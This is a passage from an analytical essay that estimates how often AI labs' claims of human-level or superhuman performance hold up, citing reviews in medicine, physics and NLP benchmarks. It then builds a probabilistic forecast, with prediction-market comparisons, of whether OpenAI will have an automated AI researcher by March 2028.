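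The cases also provide less information than their number suggests, because they depend on one another. OpenAI made 16 of the 24 claims. GPT-4's two claims come from one launch, as do o3's two, and the same people probably worded both claims in each pair. Statisticians account for this by reducing the effective number of cases. If the 20 judged claims behaved like four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 within each group, they would count as 20/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 10 independent cases. The 95% interval would then widen from 38–78% to about 31–83%. The 0.25 is illustrative, because there are far too few cases to measure the correlation.

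The table shows no rise in the success rate as models improved. Six of the ten judged claims made before 2026 were strict matches, and so were six of the ten made in 2026. With so few cases, even a 40-point difference between the two periods could easily be chance. But the rate could plausibly stay flat because labs make bolder claims as their models get better. Microsoft's 2018 claim about translation would probably be right today, but hardly anyone would consider it a milestone.

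### What reviews in other fields found

Some researchers have calculated rates from every published claim of a certain kind. The best-known example is *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which found 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of them (75%), the abstract said that AI was at least comparable to the doctors.

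The evidence was mostly weak. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, and the median study compared the AI with only four experts. Just six tested the AI in a real clinical setting. A study at high risk of bias can still reach a correct conclusion, so we can't treat the other 23 as the success rate.

The review also found two completed randomised trials, a harder test of such claims. In one, an AI for children's eye clinics diagnosed cataracts with 87% accuracy, compared with 99% for senior consultants and 98% for the same AI in an earlier, non-randomised study. In the other, doctors who used an AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it. Only the colonoscopy claim fully held up, but two trials are too few to estimate how often such claims do.

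A physics review comes closer to what we want. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard method for solving equations of fluid flow. They found 82 articles. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better and only four that it did worse.

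McGreivy and Hakim concluded that 60 of the 76 had used a weak baseline. For example, suppose an AI produces a rough answer in one second and a standard program produces a very precise one in 100 seconds. The AI seems 100 times as fast, but the standard program might produce an equally rough answer in half a second. They repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method did better in seven.

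If those ten were typical of the 60, about 42 of the 76 claims would fail and 45% would survive. This estimate is rough because the reviewers mainly chose highly cited articles to repeat, but it is the closest any of these reviews comes to a failure rate. The 45% is also not far from the 36% for self-graded claims in the table. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements, so, other things being equal, a self-graded claim of a larger improvement deserves more doubt.

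Claims that AI systems outperform people at language understanding often rest on weak human scores. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined eight popular benchmarks in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* and found that the best systems outscored people on six. But the people had often answered far fewer questions than the systems. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0% came from only 100 questions, so its standard error is about three points. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%, a lead of about the same size as that error.

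Many benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found a human score in 146 papers and none in 305. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on image benchmarks and found that 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated how much time its annotators had. Claims of superhuman performance on most of these benchmarks would have to go in the "cannot be judged" group until somebody tested people on them.

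The findings of these reviews don't apply directly to lab announcements. Academics carried out most of the medical studies, and their incentives differ from those of a company launching a product. A lab gets more publicity for an exaggeration, but also far more scrutiny. The reviewers also graded methods more often than results.

Their findings also become outdated quickly. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) covered studies up to June 2024 and found that generative AI was 15.8 percentage points less accurate than expert physicians. Most of those studies tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, which used cases from Kenya, the models' average ratings for following medical guidelines were between 4.25 and 4.72, compared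 with 2.86 for clinicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that comparisons based on written case summaries favour AI, since doctors normally examine patients. This limits what such a result means, but the models of 2024 are still a poor guide to current ones.

This delay is common. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 12,668 papers and found that the median paper tested a system that scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best one available at the time. That gap is 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it is growing by about four points a year. Reviews of academic papers are useful for learning how comparisons go wrong, but they therefore understate what the newest systems can do.

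### Will OpenAI have an automated AI researcher by March 2028?

OpenAI's next big target is due in March 2028, and its wording has already changed. According to The Decoder, the goal in October 2025 was a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run independent research projects. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, also understood it as a system that handles entire projects.

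In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI might have "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its own researchers. That is much easier to achieve. Anthropic already credits Claude with leading 26% of its AI research and development, which some people would call a significant fraction. In September, OpenAI described the goal as an automated researcher that works "under human supervision".

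A forecaster should therefore separate two events. Let *A* be that OpenAI announces by the end of March 2028 that it has an automated AI researcher. Let *M* be that by then it has a system that meets the October 2025 wording, whether or not it says so. A strict match needs both. The probability of *M* is

P(*M*) = P(*M*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*M*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

Here P(*M*|*A*) is the chance that the system meets the original wording if OpenAI announces success. The following inputs are illustrative.

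- *P(A) = 70%.* OpenAI announced its research intern on time, and the softer wording makes another announcement easier. On the other hand, the deadline is more than a year away, and Altman warned from the start that the company might completely fail to meet it.
- *P(M|A) = 40%.* This is the estimate for self-graded claims, rounded up.
- *P(M|not A) = 10%.* OpenAI might have such a system but keep quiet about it for security reasons, or because announcing it would bring obligations under its safety framework.

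The result is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 31%. The chance of a strict match, with both the announcement and the capability, is 28%. Other inputs give very different answers. The low and high cases below use the ends of the 95% interval for self-graded claims.

| | P(*A*) | P(*M*\|*A*) | P(*M*\|not *A*) | P(*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Central | 70% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
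| High | 90% | 65% | 15% | 60% |

Under the central inputs, a contract that pays $1 if OpenAI makes the announcement should cost about 70 cents, and one that pays $1 if the system meets the October 2025 wording should cost about 31 cents. If OpenAI makes the announcement, the first price rises to $1 but the second rises only to 40 cents. The announcement is weak evidence of the capability because, under these inputs, there is a 61% chance that OpenAI would make it even if the system fell short.

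The capability-based question might be priced even lower, because its resolver needs evidence from inside OpenAI. If that evidence became public in only 60% of the cases where the system qualified, and the question otherwise resolved No, the right price would be 19 cents. By contrast, Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* resolves as ambiguous if nobody publishes a result that year.

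Manifold has markets on both kinds of question, on related subjects. *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* depends on whether OpenAI reports that a model has reached the High level for self-improvement in its safety framework. In December 2025, traders gave this a 46% chance of happening by the start of 2028 and a 59% chance by the middle of that year. *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* depends on three judges, who will review the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026 and decide whether an AI did most of the work after receiving a single high-level goal. In March 2026, traders put the probability at 11%. The two markets have different thresholds and dates, so the gap between their probabilities doesn't measure the value of an announcement, and few people traded on either.

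### What evidence should change the estimate?

The best evidence about *M* would be how often agents finish long projects without help. OpenAI's success rate without intervention on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. If the odds of success kept growing at that pace, the rate would pass 90% by March 2028. This trend is a reason to set P(*M*|*A*) above 40%, although it covers only seven months and a day's task is much smaller than a research project.

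A large increase in high-level planning by OpenAI's agents would be better evidence of an autonomous researcher than another increase in agent-workdays. OpenAI reported that in August such planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and that people set the research priorities. Jungco describes the current system as a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers.

Labs may also reveal how far they trust their agents. One Manifold question is whether a leading lab will say by the end of 2027 that it lets an AI manage $10 million worth of computing by itself. A lab that gave an AI this control would be risking its own money on the AI's judgment, which is more convincing than a description in a launch post.

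Safety restrictions could delay both events. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. When it later restricted work on Astra, researchers moved most of the affected computing to other models, so short restrictions may not delay the overall programme much. A long pause across all models would delay it more.

Some news should barely change the estimate. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that Altman repeated the intern claim on stage three weeks after OpenAI first made it. The repetition suggests that OpenAI likes making such announcements, which slightly raises P(*A*), but it provides no new evidence of what the system can do.

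If OpenAI published an exact test for the automated researcher and named an outside judge, an announcement would become much more credible, and P(*M*|*A*) might rise to the 86% estimated for outside tests. But a stricter test wouldn't make the technology arrive sooner, so P(*M*) should stay near 31% and P(*A*) should fall from 70% to perhaps 30%. A forecaster who raised P(*M*|*A*) without lowering P(*A*) would overstate P(*M*).
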